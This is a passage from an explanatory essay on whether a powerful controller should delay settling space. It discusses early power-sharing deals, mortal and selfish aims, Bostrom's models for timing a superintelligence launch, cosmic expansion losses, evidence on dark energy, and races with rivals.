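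The two powers could make any of these bargains before launching any probes, for example by signing a treaty that divides the galaxies. The argument therefore counts against postponing *every* commitment, but it barely weakens the case for postponing settlement. It also applies mainly before a controller exists, because a party that already has secure control of everything knows it has won and has no equal left to bargain with.

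Early deals also carry risks. A power that became confident of taking nearly everything would want to break its promise to share. Forethought considers using AI systems that would punish a breach, or a jointly built force to enforce the terms, and is more hopeful than not that such an arrangement could work. People might also sign away resources before they understood their value. When the Russian government gave citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth in the 1990s, most people sold theirs almost immediately for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich.

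Even an agreement that everyone understood could make an unfair starting point permanent. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects to a scenario in which the distribution of wealth before advanced AI becomes permanent property rights over cosmic resources.

Forethought supports limited early commitment. It most favors power-sharing between states, though it also considers this the hardest kind of deal to achieve. It would allow private deals gradually and with safeguards. Courts or AI arbitrators could cancel agreements that were clearly unwise when made. A cap might stop anyone from staking more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim, which would limit the loss from a foolish bargain. Agreements could also settle only who owns what. Two powers that divided the galaxies between them would give up the chance of taking everything, but each could still take as long as it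 liked to decide what to do with its half.

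## The case that personal, mortal or near-term aims defeat the argument

The arguments so far concern a controller who wants the whole future to go well. A real controller might want much less. A 70-year-old ruler, for example, might hope only to stay healthy, enjoy great wealth and see a few grandchildren prosper. This ruler would not care about the galaxies lost to a century of delay, or about whether the remaining galaxies were put to better use.

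This ruler's aims are personal, mortal and near-term. These limits often occur together, but they undermine different premises of the argument for waiting.

### Which premises fail

A controller has personal aims if the benefits must go to itself or to a chosen few, such as a family or a political party. Premise 2, that the controller is an impartial maximizer, is then false. Premise 5, that thought before launch would improve the plan by more than the delay takes away, becomes weaker, because learning that digital minds deserve better treatment, for example, would not improve the plan for a controller who does not care about them. But premise 3, which concerns how much is lost by waiting, can still hold. An ageless emperor who wanted galaxies for private enjoyment, and did not mind when they arrived, would lose almost nothing by waiting a year. Such an emperor might well wait for faster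 ships, or for research into which uses of the galaxies would be most enjoyable.

A controller with mortal aims gains only if the benefit arrives within its lifetime. The physical half of premise 3 remains true, but the other half, that the controller loses roughly the same share of value from a year's delay, no longer holds, because the controller might die during that year and get nothing. The relevant quantity is the fraction of expected value, judged by the controller's own aims, that one more year of delay removes. For a patient and perfectly safe impartial maximizer, this fraction is about one part in 5 billion. For a controller who must be alive to benefit, it is at least the yearly risk of death.

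A controller with near-term aims values later goods less, even if it is sure to exist when they arrive. Such aims need not be selfish. A charity director might prefer feeding one stranger today to feeding two in fifty years. Premise 2 fails because an impartial maximizer does not care when value occurs, and this controller does. Premise 3 fails because each year of delay makes expansion worth less to the controller.

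None of this gives the 70-year-old ruler a reason to hurry the ships, because the ruler would die long before any probe reached another galaxy, whether it left now or in a century. The ruler would hurry to get better medicine and wealth closer to home. Probes might still leave early, perhaps because the ruler wanted the glory of sending them or sold the launch rights to pay for something else. Mortal and selfish aims remove the reason to wait, and what happens to distant galaxies becomes a side effect of those aims.

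### People who must live to see the benefits

A person-affecting view can give equal weight to billions of strangers, so it is not selfish. But because everyone now alive is mortal, someone who wants to benefit them faces much the same deadline as the ruler.

In his 2003 paper, Bostrom asked what a person-affecting utilitarian should do. Such a person would consider extinction bad only for its effects on people who exist or will exist anyway.

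The answer depends on whether anyone alive today could survive long enough to use the resources of space. If that chance is negligible, sudden extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years from each of the 6 billion people alive when Bostrom wrote. He put a disaster of that size in the same broad class as poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing it would be very important but would not automatically take priority over everything else.

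Bostrom thought some people alive today might survive long enough to benefit from cosmic expansion. Medicine might learn to halt and reverse aging within decades, and technological forecasts are so unreliable that he considered it unjustified to put the probability below about 1%. The survivors might use cosmic resources to expand their minds and live for billions of subjective years. If well-being kept rising with resources, even a 1% chance of such a life would have enormous expected value.

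A person-affecting utilitarian who accepts this wants humanity to avoid catastrophe but also wants people alive now to survive until the benefits arrive, which favors faster technology. Bostrom concluded that this utilitarian has to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk of death from old age, while a total utilitarian, who counts possible future people equally, should always choose safety over speed.

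The delay justified by the same gain in safety differs greatly between the two views. If people have 40 years left on average and die at a constant rate, about 2.5% of them die each year. Raising the chance of success from 99% to 100% would then justify a delay of about five months. Bostrom's figure on the total view is 10 million years.

### When to launch superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) examines this conflict in a series of mathematical models. The paper is about when to launch superintelligence, roughly AI far more capable than people, not about when to settle space. It considers only people who already exist. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, because aging and disease will kill nearly everyone now alive if nothing changes.

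The simplest model offers a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. But the launch may kill everyone immediately, with probability x. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

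This holds for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the highest risk worth taking would be one in three.

In the next model, people can wait while safety research reduces the risk, but some of them die in the meantime. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). If research cuts the risk by a fraction g each year, let r = −ln(1 − g), which is close to g when g is small. Bostrom's solution is equivalent to waiting until the risk of catastrophe has fallen to

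(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Above that level, a little more research saves more expected years of life than ordinary deaths take away. Below it, the deaths take away more. If the risk starts at 50%, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly cut in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

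A short wait is best when research is very slow, because waiting gains little, and when it is very fast, because the work is soon done. Bostrom finds that a long wait is best only when the starting risk is very high and progress is neither too fast nor too slow.

The constant death rate probably makes these waits too short. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, less than 1% of the world's population, but in the model 2.5% of people die each year from the start. Most people are young enough that their risk will stay low for decades, so fewer people would die during a wait of a few years than the model implies.

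### Discounting, diminishing returns and a late pause

In Bostrom's basic model, people who care less about the distant future should wait longer. With a 50% starting risk that falls by 5% a year, a 3% discount rate lengthens the best wait from about 9 years to about 15. Launching superintelligence risks the next few decades of life to gain centuries later, and discounting makes those centuries less attractive. Launching space settlement doesn't require the controller to risk its next few decades, so discounting makes delay less attractive. Discounting can also favor an earlier launch in Bostrom's models if life after a successful launch would be much better as well as longer, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

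Diminishing returns from a longer life also favor caution. Few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, which suggests that they value extra years less when they already expect many. If the value of a life is proportional to its length raised to the power of 0.74, a typical estimate from health economics, the 97% limit in the simplest model falls to about 93%. The best waiting times become somewhat longer, but the overall pattern hardly changes.

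The later models separate the years before anyone can build the system from a deliberate pause once it exists. Researchers learn much faster when they can test the real system and use it to help them. Bostrom assumes very rapid progress for a few weeks or months, fast progress for about a year, and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out. The best pause once the system exists is often months or a few years long. In many of the scenarios, it is also best to speed up the earlier work so that this period of faster learning starts sooner.

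If researchers can run safety tests during the pause, they should let the results determine its length, launching sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. Bostrom cautions that the models do not by themselves support any particular policy, partly because a badly run pause could push development toward less careful countries or become a permanent ban.

### What carries over to space settlement

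The 97% figure does not apply to delaying cosmic expansion, because superintelligence might cure the people who are waiting for it, while a probe sent to another galaxy would not. A controller able to send probes to billions of galaxies would also probably have superintelligence already, along with whatever medicine it could provide, so the deaths that count so heavily against delay in Bostrom's models might be much rarer by then.

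The method still applies, because a controller can compare what it gains from another year of waiting with what it loses, including deaths if the benefits must reach particular people. The reasoning about a late pause also applies, because a controller would learn more about whether its probes follow instructions by testing finished ones than by theorizing about them decades earlier. If research has diminishing returns, the controller would learn most of what it could in the first few years.

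### Objections to counting only existing people

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) objects that the paper considers only people alive today, which he finds strikingly unlike Bostrom's earlier work. Bostrom says openly that he is leaving the interests of future generations for later. Häggström calls this "a kind of deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions as mere results of a calculation. He insists that Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish first, since a disaster might happen before the rest of the analysis appears.

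In reply to similar complaints from other readers, Bostrom said that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it could be part of a more plausible view and was worth studying separately. He conceded that people might well quote the paper without its qualifications. He also argued that governments act more as if they want to benefit their present citizens than as if they care equally about everyone who might ever live.

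Häggström's second complaint is that the models measure people's welfare and largely leave out what people want. He expects that most people would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in order to live to 1,000. Bostrom's paper considers people's concern for their relatives. Old people may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while the young may want an earlier one for their parents', and Bostrom suggests that these effects may roughly cancel out. But this leaves out concern for generations not yet born. Bostrom said that a wish for the world not to end would need a separate analysis.

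A controller with mostly personal aims might be much more patient than one with only personal aims, because even a modest concern for later generations can justify a longer wait. One reader tested the basic model by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who came after them. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, that sacrifice would justify waiting about 22 years instead of 9, and the risk at launch would drop from 32% to 16%.

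Häggström argues that nobody should take such a gamble without the informed agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and he calls Bostrom's silence on the matter shockingly elitist. Bostrom replied to a related criticism that in the surgery comparison the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that analyzing the tradeoffs can inform whoever decides. This defends the calculation but does not settle who has the right to act on it. That question is at least as pressing for a controller, who by definition can act without anyone's agreement.

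Another reader pointed out that the simplest model treats a 97% chance of killing everyone as no worse than certainly killing 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the certain killing monstrous, yet anyone who cares at all about future generations should prefer it to the gamble, which would probably leave no one to have descendants. Bostrom replied that the model shows only which choice raises life expectancy, not what level of risk is acceptable, and that his later models include some of the missing factors. He added that deliberately killing a random group of people may be morally different from letting a risky technology go ahead.

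Several readers also objected that death is not the worst possible outcome. In the models, a launch either kills people or gives everyone a longer life. But the few people in charge of a superintelligence might use it to dominate everyone else forever. A controller with personal aims could do this, so a model in which success benefits everyone may be of little use for predicting what happens when such a controller succeeds.

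### A death risk beside the cosmic loss

Life tables show how much larger the annual cost of waiting is for a mortal controller. Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera (2026), in *United States Life Tables, 2024*, put the chance that a 70-year-old American will die before turning 71 at 1.8%. The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, which uses deaths from 2023, gives 2.3% for men and 1.5% for women. A year of delay puts about 2 parts in 10 billion of the reachable universe out of reach, so

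0.018 ÷ 0.0000000002 = 90 million

A 70-year-old has about a 1.8% chance of dying within a year. At Ord's rate, the reachable universe shrinks by about 2 parts in 10 billion a year, so the annual risk of death is about eight orders of magnitude larger than the physical loss. The reachable universe would take about 90 million years to shrink by 1.8%.

Even if the controller were younger or had better health care, the risk of death would far exceed the physical loss. At 30, the yearly risk in the tables that Arias and colleagues compiled is about 0.13%, which is 6 million times the physical loss. For some benefits, the controller would lose more by waiting than the risk of death suggests. A 70-year-old has an average of 16 years left, so someone that age who wanted to enjoy a pleasure every day from now on would lose about 6% of it by starting a year late.

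About 24% of 70-year-olds die before they reach 80. If a 70-year-old ruler would get nothing from a plan after death, waiting ten years would be worthwhile only if it made the plan at least about 32% better. A patient, impartial maximizer in a perfectly safe world would need an improvement of only one part in 500 million to justify the same delay.

### Successors and longer lives

The controller's death matters this much only if the outcome loses its value when the controller dies. A 70-year-old donor can leave money to a foundation without living to see it spent, and a mortal controller with impartial aims can likewise hand its power to a successor. Its death then adds only the risk that the successor will abandon the plan or carry it out badly.

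If a controller has a 1.8% yearly risk of death and there is a one in a thousand chance that its successor would waste everything, each year of waiting adds an expected loss of 0.0018%. That is 90,000 times the physical loss, but it comes to less than 0.2% over a century. A controller that expected a century of thought to improve its plans by several percent should still wait, though it should put more effort into choosing a successor than into limiting the loss of galaxies.

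Successive leaders could also delay for too long. Bostrom worries that if the people in charge are never very old or very sick, each group may prefer to put off the launch for a few decades, and the next group may then have its own reasons to delay again. He thinks competition would probably prevent this where there are many actors, but sees a more serious danger where a single actor or an international body controls the timing. A secure controller of space settlement would be in that position.

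A selfish controller has no use for a successor, but it could try to live longer. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that medicine will slow age-related decline by 90% within five years. A 50-year wait would then carry less risk of death than a ten-year wait does now. A controller with a life expectancy of 1,400 years would have about a 7% chance of dying during a century of waiting, so waiting would be worthwhile if it improved the controller's own prospects by about 8%. It might also live to receive something from the nearer stars, though not from other galaxies.

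Life extension would make a controller much less likely to die while waiting, but that risk would still far outweigh the physical loss from delay. A life expectancy of 1,400 years implies a yearly risk of death more than 3 million times as large as the share of the universe that a year's delay puts out of reach. The two would be equal only for a controller that expected to live for 5 billion years. An AI controller might not age, but it would still lose more to its own mortality than to the expansion of the universe unless its yearly risk of destruction was below one in 5 billion.

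## How much a delay physically loses

Ord's figure of one part in 5 billion a year follows from how far light can travel in a universe whose expansion is accelerating. No ship can travel farther than that, because nothing moves faster than light.

### Comoving distance

The distance to a far-off galaxy grows while a ship travels there, so it is a poor measure of how much of the journey remains. Cosmologists instead use comoving distance, which divides out the expansion of space and is set to match today's distances. A galaxy now 10 billion light years away stays at a comoving distance of 10 billion light years, apart from any small motion of its own. Davis (2026), in *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics*, describes comoving coordinates as labels for positions in space, which move closer together or farther apart as the universe changes size.

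The scale factor, a, is the size of the universe relative to its size today. When a reaches 2, galaxies outside the Local Group will be twice as far away as they are now, and light will need two years to cross one comoving light year. In general, light covers 1/a comoving light years per year, so its progress from galaxy to galaxy slows as the universe expands.

In the standard cosmological model, distances will eventually double every 12 billion years. Light will then cover half as much comoving distance in each doubling time as in the one before. Because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2, the total distance light can cover is twice what it covers in the first doubling time. If space were already expanding at that steady rate, light would cover about 8.7 billion comoving light years in the first 12 billion years and 17.3 billion in all. The universe is proportionally expanding somewhat faster than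 that today, which lowers the limit to 16.5 billion, the radius of the reachable universe. Without accelerating expansion, light could eventually reach any galaxy.

### The loss from a year's delay

A ship that leaves a year late misses the first year of travel. Since a equals 1 today, light would have covered one comoving light year in that time, so the reachable radius shrinks by one light year a year. A small proportional cut in the radius cuts the volume by about three times as much:

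yearly loss ≈ 3 × 1 light year ÷ 16.5 billion light years ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

That is one part in 5.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one in 5 billion. The lost volume is a shell one light year thick, equal in volume to about 3,400 cubes a million light years on each side. Ord estimates 0.0009 galaxies per cube, which gives the three galaxies lost each year. His calculated total is 17.5 billion galaxies, which he rounds up to 20 billion because the count is uncertain, so dividing the rounded figures (20 billion by 5 billion) gives four galaxies instead of three.

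The first two rows below apply the formula to short delays. The rest are Ord's percentages, rewritten as fractions.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 100 years | 1 in 50 million |
| 1,000 years | 1 in 5 million |
| 1 million years | 1 in 5,000 |
| 10 million years | 1 in 500 |
| 100 million years | 1 in 50 |
| 1 billion years | 1 in 5 |
| 10 billion years | 4 in 5 |
| 150 billion years | All but about 3 in a billion |

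For delays of up to about 100 million years, the loss is proportional to the delay. A delay of a thousand years loses about 3,000 galaxies, and a delay of a million years loses more than 3 million. After 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group would remain within reach, so a controller who wanted only those would lose none of them to the expansion of space.

With a slower ship, a year's delay loses nearly the same share of the reachable galaxies, because the ship's range and the distance the delay takes off that range both shrink in proportion to its speed. At 10% of light speed, a civilization could reach about 20 million galaxies and would lose one roughly every 300 years. Ord finds that these proportions hold from light speed down to about 2% of it. Below that, the result depends on how galaxies cluster near the Milky Way, and below about 0.2% a ship might never escape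 the Milky Way.

The share lost hardly depends on the number of galaxies either. If discoveries of faint galaxies raised the total tenfold, a year's delay would lose ten times as many galaxies but about the same share. The formula assumes that galaxies are spread about as densely near the edge as elsewhere, which is reasonable because their distribution evens out over distances above roughly 300 million light years.

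Delay causes a slightly larger proportional loss if the controller ignores the most distant reachable galaxies. These are the galaxies that delay puts out of reach, and a controller might consider them the least useful because even light would take an almost unlimited time to get to them. By Ord's figures, a ship at light speed could reach half the reachable galaxies within 30 billion years and 99% within 100 billion. If the controller counts only the nearer half, its useful radius is 13.1 billion light years. A year's delay still shortens that radius by one light year, so the loss is one part in 4.4 billion.

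### Energy that stars burn in the meantime

Delay also gives stars more time to burn. How much this matters depends on which kinds of energy the controller can use.

The largest store is the mass of the stars. The Sun radiates about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, so by E = mc² it loses 4.4 billion kilograms a second, or one part in 14 trillion of its mass each year. Ord estimates that stars will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light over their whole lives. If a civilization could convert any reasonable fraction of the stars' mass into energy, the starlight that escaped before it arrived would hardly matter.

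One possible method is to drop matter into a black hole. The matter heats up as it spirals inward and gives off light with energy equivalent to 5.7% of its mass. The Sun's yearly output is one part in 800 billion of that smaller supply, still about 150 times smaller than the share lost each year to cosmic expansion. Ord notes that the engineering would be hard.

A civilization limited to nuclear fusion would measure its losses in hydrogen. Fusing hydrogen into helium turns about 0.7% of its mass into energy, so the Sun uses up roughly 2 × 10¹⁹ kilograms of hydrogen a year, or one part in 70 billion of the hydrogen it contains. Most of this hydrogen lies outside the core, where the Sun will never burn it, but a civilization that could extract it would have much more fuel than the Sun does. For such a civilization, expansion would still be the larger loss, by a factor of about 13.

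A civilization that can only collect starlight loses the most by delaying. The Sun will shine for about another 5 billion years, so each year of waiting wastes about one part in 5 billion of its remaining light. By coincidence, this is about the same as the loss from expansion.

Ord's figures allow a rough estimate for the whole reachable universe. Its stars produce about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, or 1.3 × 10⁵⁴ joules a year. Its total energy is around 10⁷⁰ joules, of which 31% is not dark energy. Less than 0.001% of that part will ever become starlight, so at most about 3 × 10⁶⁴ joules. A year's starlight is therefore at least one part in 25 billion of all the starlight there will ever be. If the true amount is only a fifth of that maximum, the share rises to one part in 5 billion. Adding that to the loss from expansion would give a combined loss of about one part in 2.5 billion a year.

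This is an imperfect measure of what a delay loses, because a distant galaxy's light goes to waste until a ship arrives, even if the ship leaves now. A delay wastes only the additional light emitted before the later arrival. The ship arrives late by more than the length of the delay, because it must cross space that has expanded more. A ship bound for a galaxy 13.1 billion light years away would arrive when the universe was about five times its present size, so leaving one year late would make it arrive about five years late. By then most stars like today's Sun will have burned out, but the smallest red dwarfs will shine for trillions of years. Arriving five years late would waste less than one part in 100 billion of their remaining light.

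### Whether dark energy is changing

All these figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, stays constant. Recent measurements have raised doubts about that.

The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) maps galaxies to work out how fast the universe expanded at different times. Sound waves in the hot early universe left pairs of galaxies slightly more likely to be about 490 million light years apart, on today's scale, than other distances apart. Astronomers can calculate this distance, so they use it as a ruler. Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) explains that the ruler's apparent size at different distances shows how the expansion has changed over 11 billion years.

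The March 2025 DESI results strengthened earlier hints that dark energy changes over time, according to Berkeley Lab's *New DESI Results Strengthen Hints That Dark Energy May Evolve* (2025). Fermilab put the strength of the evidence at 2.8 to 4.2 sigma, depending on which other data the researchers added. The usual standard for a discovery is 5 sigma. Chance alone would produce a 3-sigma result about 0.3% of the time, and many such results have disappeared as more data arrived.

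Much of that range came from the choice of supernovae, exploding stars whose known brightness reveals their distance. *Probing dynamical dark energy with late-time data* (2026) reports 2.8 sigma with the Pantheon+ catalog and 4.2 with the Dark Energy Survey's catalog. The higher figure fell to 3.2 after the survey recalibrated its supernovae, according to *Study of dynamical dark energy using DESI DR2 BAO* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2026). That paper also tested five formulas for how dark energy might vary, with three supernova catalogs, and found between 2.1 and 3.7 sigma.

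Combining the two catalogs did not settle the matter. *Supernovae Unite* (Tucker, 2026) analyzes 2,884 supernovae together with the DESI measurements and the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Two standard statistical methods gave 2.5 and 3.1 sigma evidence for change. A Bayesian comparison, which penalizes a theory for extra adjustable numbers, showed only a weak preference for it.

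However, supernovae cannot be the whole explanation. *DDELenS* (2026) describes a joint analysis of the full Dark Energy Survey, DESI and the microwave background that found a 3.0 sigma preference for changing dark energy, or 2.6 sigma without supernovae. DESI's measurements alone show no significant preference, but *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) found 2.8 sigma after adding the microwave background. The hint therefore comes from a mismatch between kinds of data, and an undetected error in one of them could produce it. These analyses also share many observations, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

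The latest evidence is mixed. Space Daily reports that a more precise DESI result in July 2026 moved one piece of the evidence back toward constant dark energy. But Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reported in November that the Dark Energy Survey's final results do not quite fit the leading theory. Cosmologists still disagree about the DESI findings. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) reports that Catherine Heymans is "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected, while George Efstathiou is even more confident that the DESI team has misinterpreted its data.

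### What a change would do to the cost of delay

Cosmologists describe dark energy by a number w, its pressure divided by its energy density. Davis explains that this density is proportional to a^(−3(1+w)), where a is the scale factor, which measures how much space has expanded. If w is −1, the density stays constant as space expands. Dark energy thins out and the acceleration weakens if w is higher, while a lower w makes it grow denser and strengthens the acceleration.

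For any constant w, the reachable radius in billions of light years is

14.4 × ∫₀¹ du ÷ √(0.308u³ + 0.692u^(3(1+w)))

Here u is 1/a, and 0.308 and 0.692 are Ord's values for the present shares of matter and dark energy. The yearly loss is three divided by the radius.

| w | Reachable radius (billion light years) | Share lost per year | Galaxies lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 6.5 | 1 in 2.2 billion | 0.5 |
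| −1.1 | 14.3 | 1 in 4.8 billion | 2 |
| −1 | 16.5 | 1 in 5.5 billion | 3 |
| −0.9 | 19.4 | 1 in 6.5 billion | 4 |
| −0.6 | 42 | 1 in 14 billion | 20 |
| −1/3 or higher | Unlimited | None | None |

If dark energy is weaker, a delay loses a smaller fraction of the reachable galaxies, but it can lose a larger number of them, because a larger reachable region has a larger surface. At w = −0.6, a year's delay would lose about 20 galaxies out of more than 300 billion. Heyl (2013), in *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel*, likewise found that a rocket's range grows as w rises and becomes infinite at −1/3.

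An infinite range would not necessarily mean infinite resources. Ord points out that most matter may eventually decay, so a ship that traveled long enough might find only particles too thinly spread to be worth collecting.

Researchers who test for changing dark energy often assume w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a). The best fit in *Supernovae Unite* has w₀ = −0.861 and wₐ = −0.60, which means dark energy was once stronger than a constant would be and is now weakening. If this formula continued to hold, the expansion would stop accelerating roughly 10 billion years from now, shortly before w rose above −1/3 at about 1.9 times the universe's present size. Every galaxy would then remain reachable in principle, and the loss from the shrinking edge would disappear. But researchers chose the formula because it describes the past simply, and nothing in the data shows that dark energy will follow it for another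 10 billion years.

Dark energy might also weaken enough for gravity to pull everything back together in a "Big Crunch", which Schilling calls a remote possibility. Time would then be the limit. Suppose the collapse came in 20 billion years, ships traveled at almost light speed, and distances stayed roughly as they are until near the end. The number of galaxies reached grows with the cube of the time available, and each is useful only until the collapse, so the total years of use across all of them grows with the fourth power of the time available. A year's delay would therefore lose about four parts in 20 billion, again one in 5 billion.

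If w stayed below −1, expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms in a "Big Rip". At w = −1.1 this would happen in roughly 110 billion years, so the time lost to a delay would add only slightly to the loss in the table. At w = −2 it would happen in about 11 billion years and the lost time would matter more, but that value is far from what the measurements suggest.

### Computing in a colder universe

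Some resources might become more useful with time. Under Landauer's principle, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit is proportional to temperature. The cosmic microwave background is now 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, and a computer would have to use energy to run any colder. The background cools as space expands. In 500 billion years it should be about a trillionth as warm as today, so a given amount of energy could erase about a trillion times as many bits.

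The cooling would stop after about 1.4 trillion years, at around 10⁻³⁰ degrees, because expanding space has a faint radiation of its own that does not fade. The 10³⁰-fold gain that Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković proposed in their 2017 paper on aestivation comes from the ratio between 2.7 degrees and this minimum. A civilization could get that gain only very slowly, because every erasure warms the machine slightly and the machine then takes a long time to cool. Ord adds that it may be impossible to build hardware that works reliably at such temperatures.

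If the proposal is right, a civilization that mainly wants computation loses nothing by starting to compute late. If it wants as much total computation as possible, it still loses galaxies by setting out late, at the usual rate of one part in 5 billion a year. But distant galaxies may hardly matter for a single enormous calculation whose parts must come together in one place, because they would have to send in their results before expansion cut them off, while the universe was still fairly warm. Ord estimates that a billion of them might contribute only about as much as one galaxy could compute 500 billion years from now.

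Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel rejected the proposal in 2019, arguing that it wrongly assumes a computer can get rid of its waste only by heating the background radiation. Today's universe contains many systems that are far from their most disordered state and could absorb the waste instead, although the assumption may hold in the distant future.

For example, a computer can remove an unwanted bit by swapping it with a blank space on a memory tape. Each swap uses up one blank, whatever the temperature, so waiting for the universe to cool would not make the tape last longer. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel concluded that a civilization would gain nothing by saving such reserves for later. If they are right, the colder future gives a controller no extra reason to wait, and a controller that sits idle loses whatever order the stars destroy in the meantime.

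### What would overturn the estimate

A resource that will last T more years loses about one part in T for each year it goes unused, or a few times that if the delay also reduces how much of it the controller can reach. A year's delay would lose as much as one part in a million only if most of what the controller wanted would disappear within a few million years. No value of w in the table implies a loss nearly that fast, and even the least favorable assumptions about starlight only double or triple Ord's figure.

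A sudden change in physics could make the loss from a delay larger. Maps of past expansion could not show that dark energy was about to change abruptly, or that empty space was about to decay into another state. The universe's survival for 13.8 billion years is weaker evidence than it seems against a natural risk as high as one in a million a year, because anyone able to look back would see a long and peaceful past, even if surviving that long had been very unlikely.

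The estimate also assumes that the reachable galaxies are unclaimed. If other civilizations are already spreading toward them, a controller could lose territory to those civilizations much faster than to the expansion of space.

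## Whether rivals or alien civilizations make delay expensive

The estimate of one part in 5 billion a year leaves out whatever rivals take during a delay. How much they take depends on how quickly they grow and how far away they start. Rival states, companies or AI systems would start in the same solar system, perhaps in the same year. Alien rivals, if there are any, are probably hundreds of millions of light years away.

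### How a short lead becomes a large one

A race between rivals on Earth would probably begin with industry in the solar system. Machines that build copies of themselves can multiply for as long as they have material and energy. The researcher Carl Shulman gives the example of robotic industry that doubles 12 times a year. After one year, that industry would be 2¹² = 4,096 times its original size. A state that started a year late with the same machines would face a rival that already had robots on the Moon and the asteroids, and too much industry for anyone to dislodge it.

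If both sides keep doubling at the same rate, the ratio stays at 4,096 to 1. It becomes permanent when they run out of unclaimed material, and the latecomer ends up with less than 0.03% of the total.

In such a race, pausing even a month to think greatly reduces a power's share. Suppose two equal powers would each get half of the solar system's material if they started together. A power that waits a month falls one doubling behind and gets a third instead of a half, which is a loss of a third of its share. Over the same month, the expansion of space removes about one part in 60 billion of the reachable universe.

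Slower growth makes a lead less decisive. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg 2013) models how machines could turn Mercury into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. The machines start with one square kilometer of solar panels, and each batch of material takes five years to become working collectors. Taking the planet apart takes 31 years, and most of the digging happens in the last four. On average, the collecting area multiplies by about 3.4 each year. Even at this rate, a power that started a year after its rival would end up with about 23% of the material instead of half, losing more than half its share.

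### The energy needed to reach every galaxy

Once the swarm existed, the launches could be very quick. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the swarm turns a third of the Sun's output into usable power and that launchers such as electromagnetic guns pass half of that on to the probes. The probes carry rockets only for braking. A speck of dust could destroy a fast probe, so the plan sends 40 probes to each galaxy at 99% of light speed, and two at the lower speeds.

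| Braking method | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies targeted | Launch time, 30-gram payload | Launch time, 500-ton payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| None (expansion of space slows the probe) | 99% | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

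The totals are lower than Ord's partly because they include only bright galaxies. The payload is the part that copies itself on arrival. The 500-ton figure comes from a cautious 1980 design. The 30-gram figure is more speculative and rests partly on a comparison with acorns, which can weigh as little as a gram and grow into trees that produce more acorns.

The small payload would make a controller's position harder to secure. A rival with 1% of the swarm could launch fusion-braked probes at every galaxy within their range in 25 days, compared with six hours for the whole swarm. The controller would therefore have to be able to stop every launch, not just be the strongest power. With 500-ton payloads, the same rival would need more than a million years, giving the controller plenty of time to notice.

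### Racing for distant galaxies

Sandberg asks how two groups should compete if they start from the same place at the same time. He assumes that nobody can gain by seizing a galaxy that someone else has claimed, because the defenders could destroy its resources before giving them up. If each group can see what the other is doing, the group with more energy wins everything. It sends probes as heavy as its rival's to the same destinations and uses its extra energy to make them faster. The group with less energy could concentrate it on a few targets, but the other group could respond by doing the same.

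The weaker group's best hope is to launch early and in secret. Otherwise both sides might sensibly wait for better engines, and the richer one would then win. But dust and radiation limit how fast a probe can safely travel, and near that limit extra energy brings little advantage. The groups may then gamble on probes that are quite likely to fail.

Sandberg finds that it is often better to expand nearby before launching far. In one example, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources launches immediately toward a target 200 light years away, travels at 83% of light speed, and arrives after 240 years. A weaker group that also launches immediately can reach only 55% of light speed, so it would take 361 years. If it first gathers resources from its surroundings and then puts them all into a faster launch, it can arrive after 214 years. To arrive first, it must gather for between 7 and 40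 years, because after that its rival's head start is too great. The stronger group could also gather resources first.

So a competitor can postpone its distant launches without losing much while it builds up resources closer to home. It could think about what to do with the galaxies during those years, but it would have a strong incentive to use most of its computing power for winning.

The overtaking condition that favored waiting for better engines applies to rivals too. Suppose that a front of settlement moves outward at 95% of light speed, and a rival launches ships at 99% a million years later. Ignoring the expansion of space, the faster ships catch up after

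1,000,000 ÷ (1/0.95 − 1/0.99) ≈ 24 million light years

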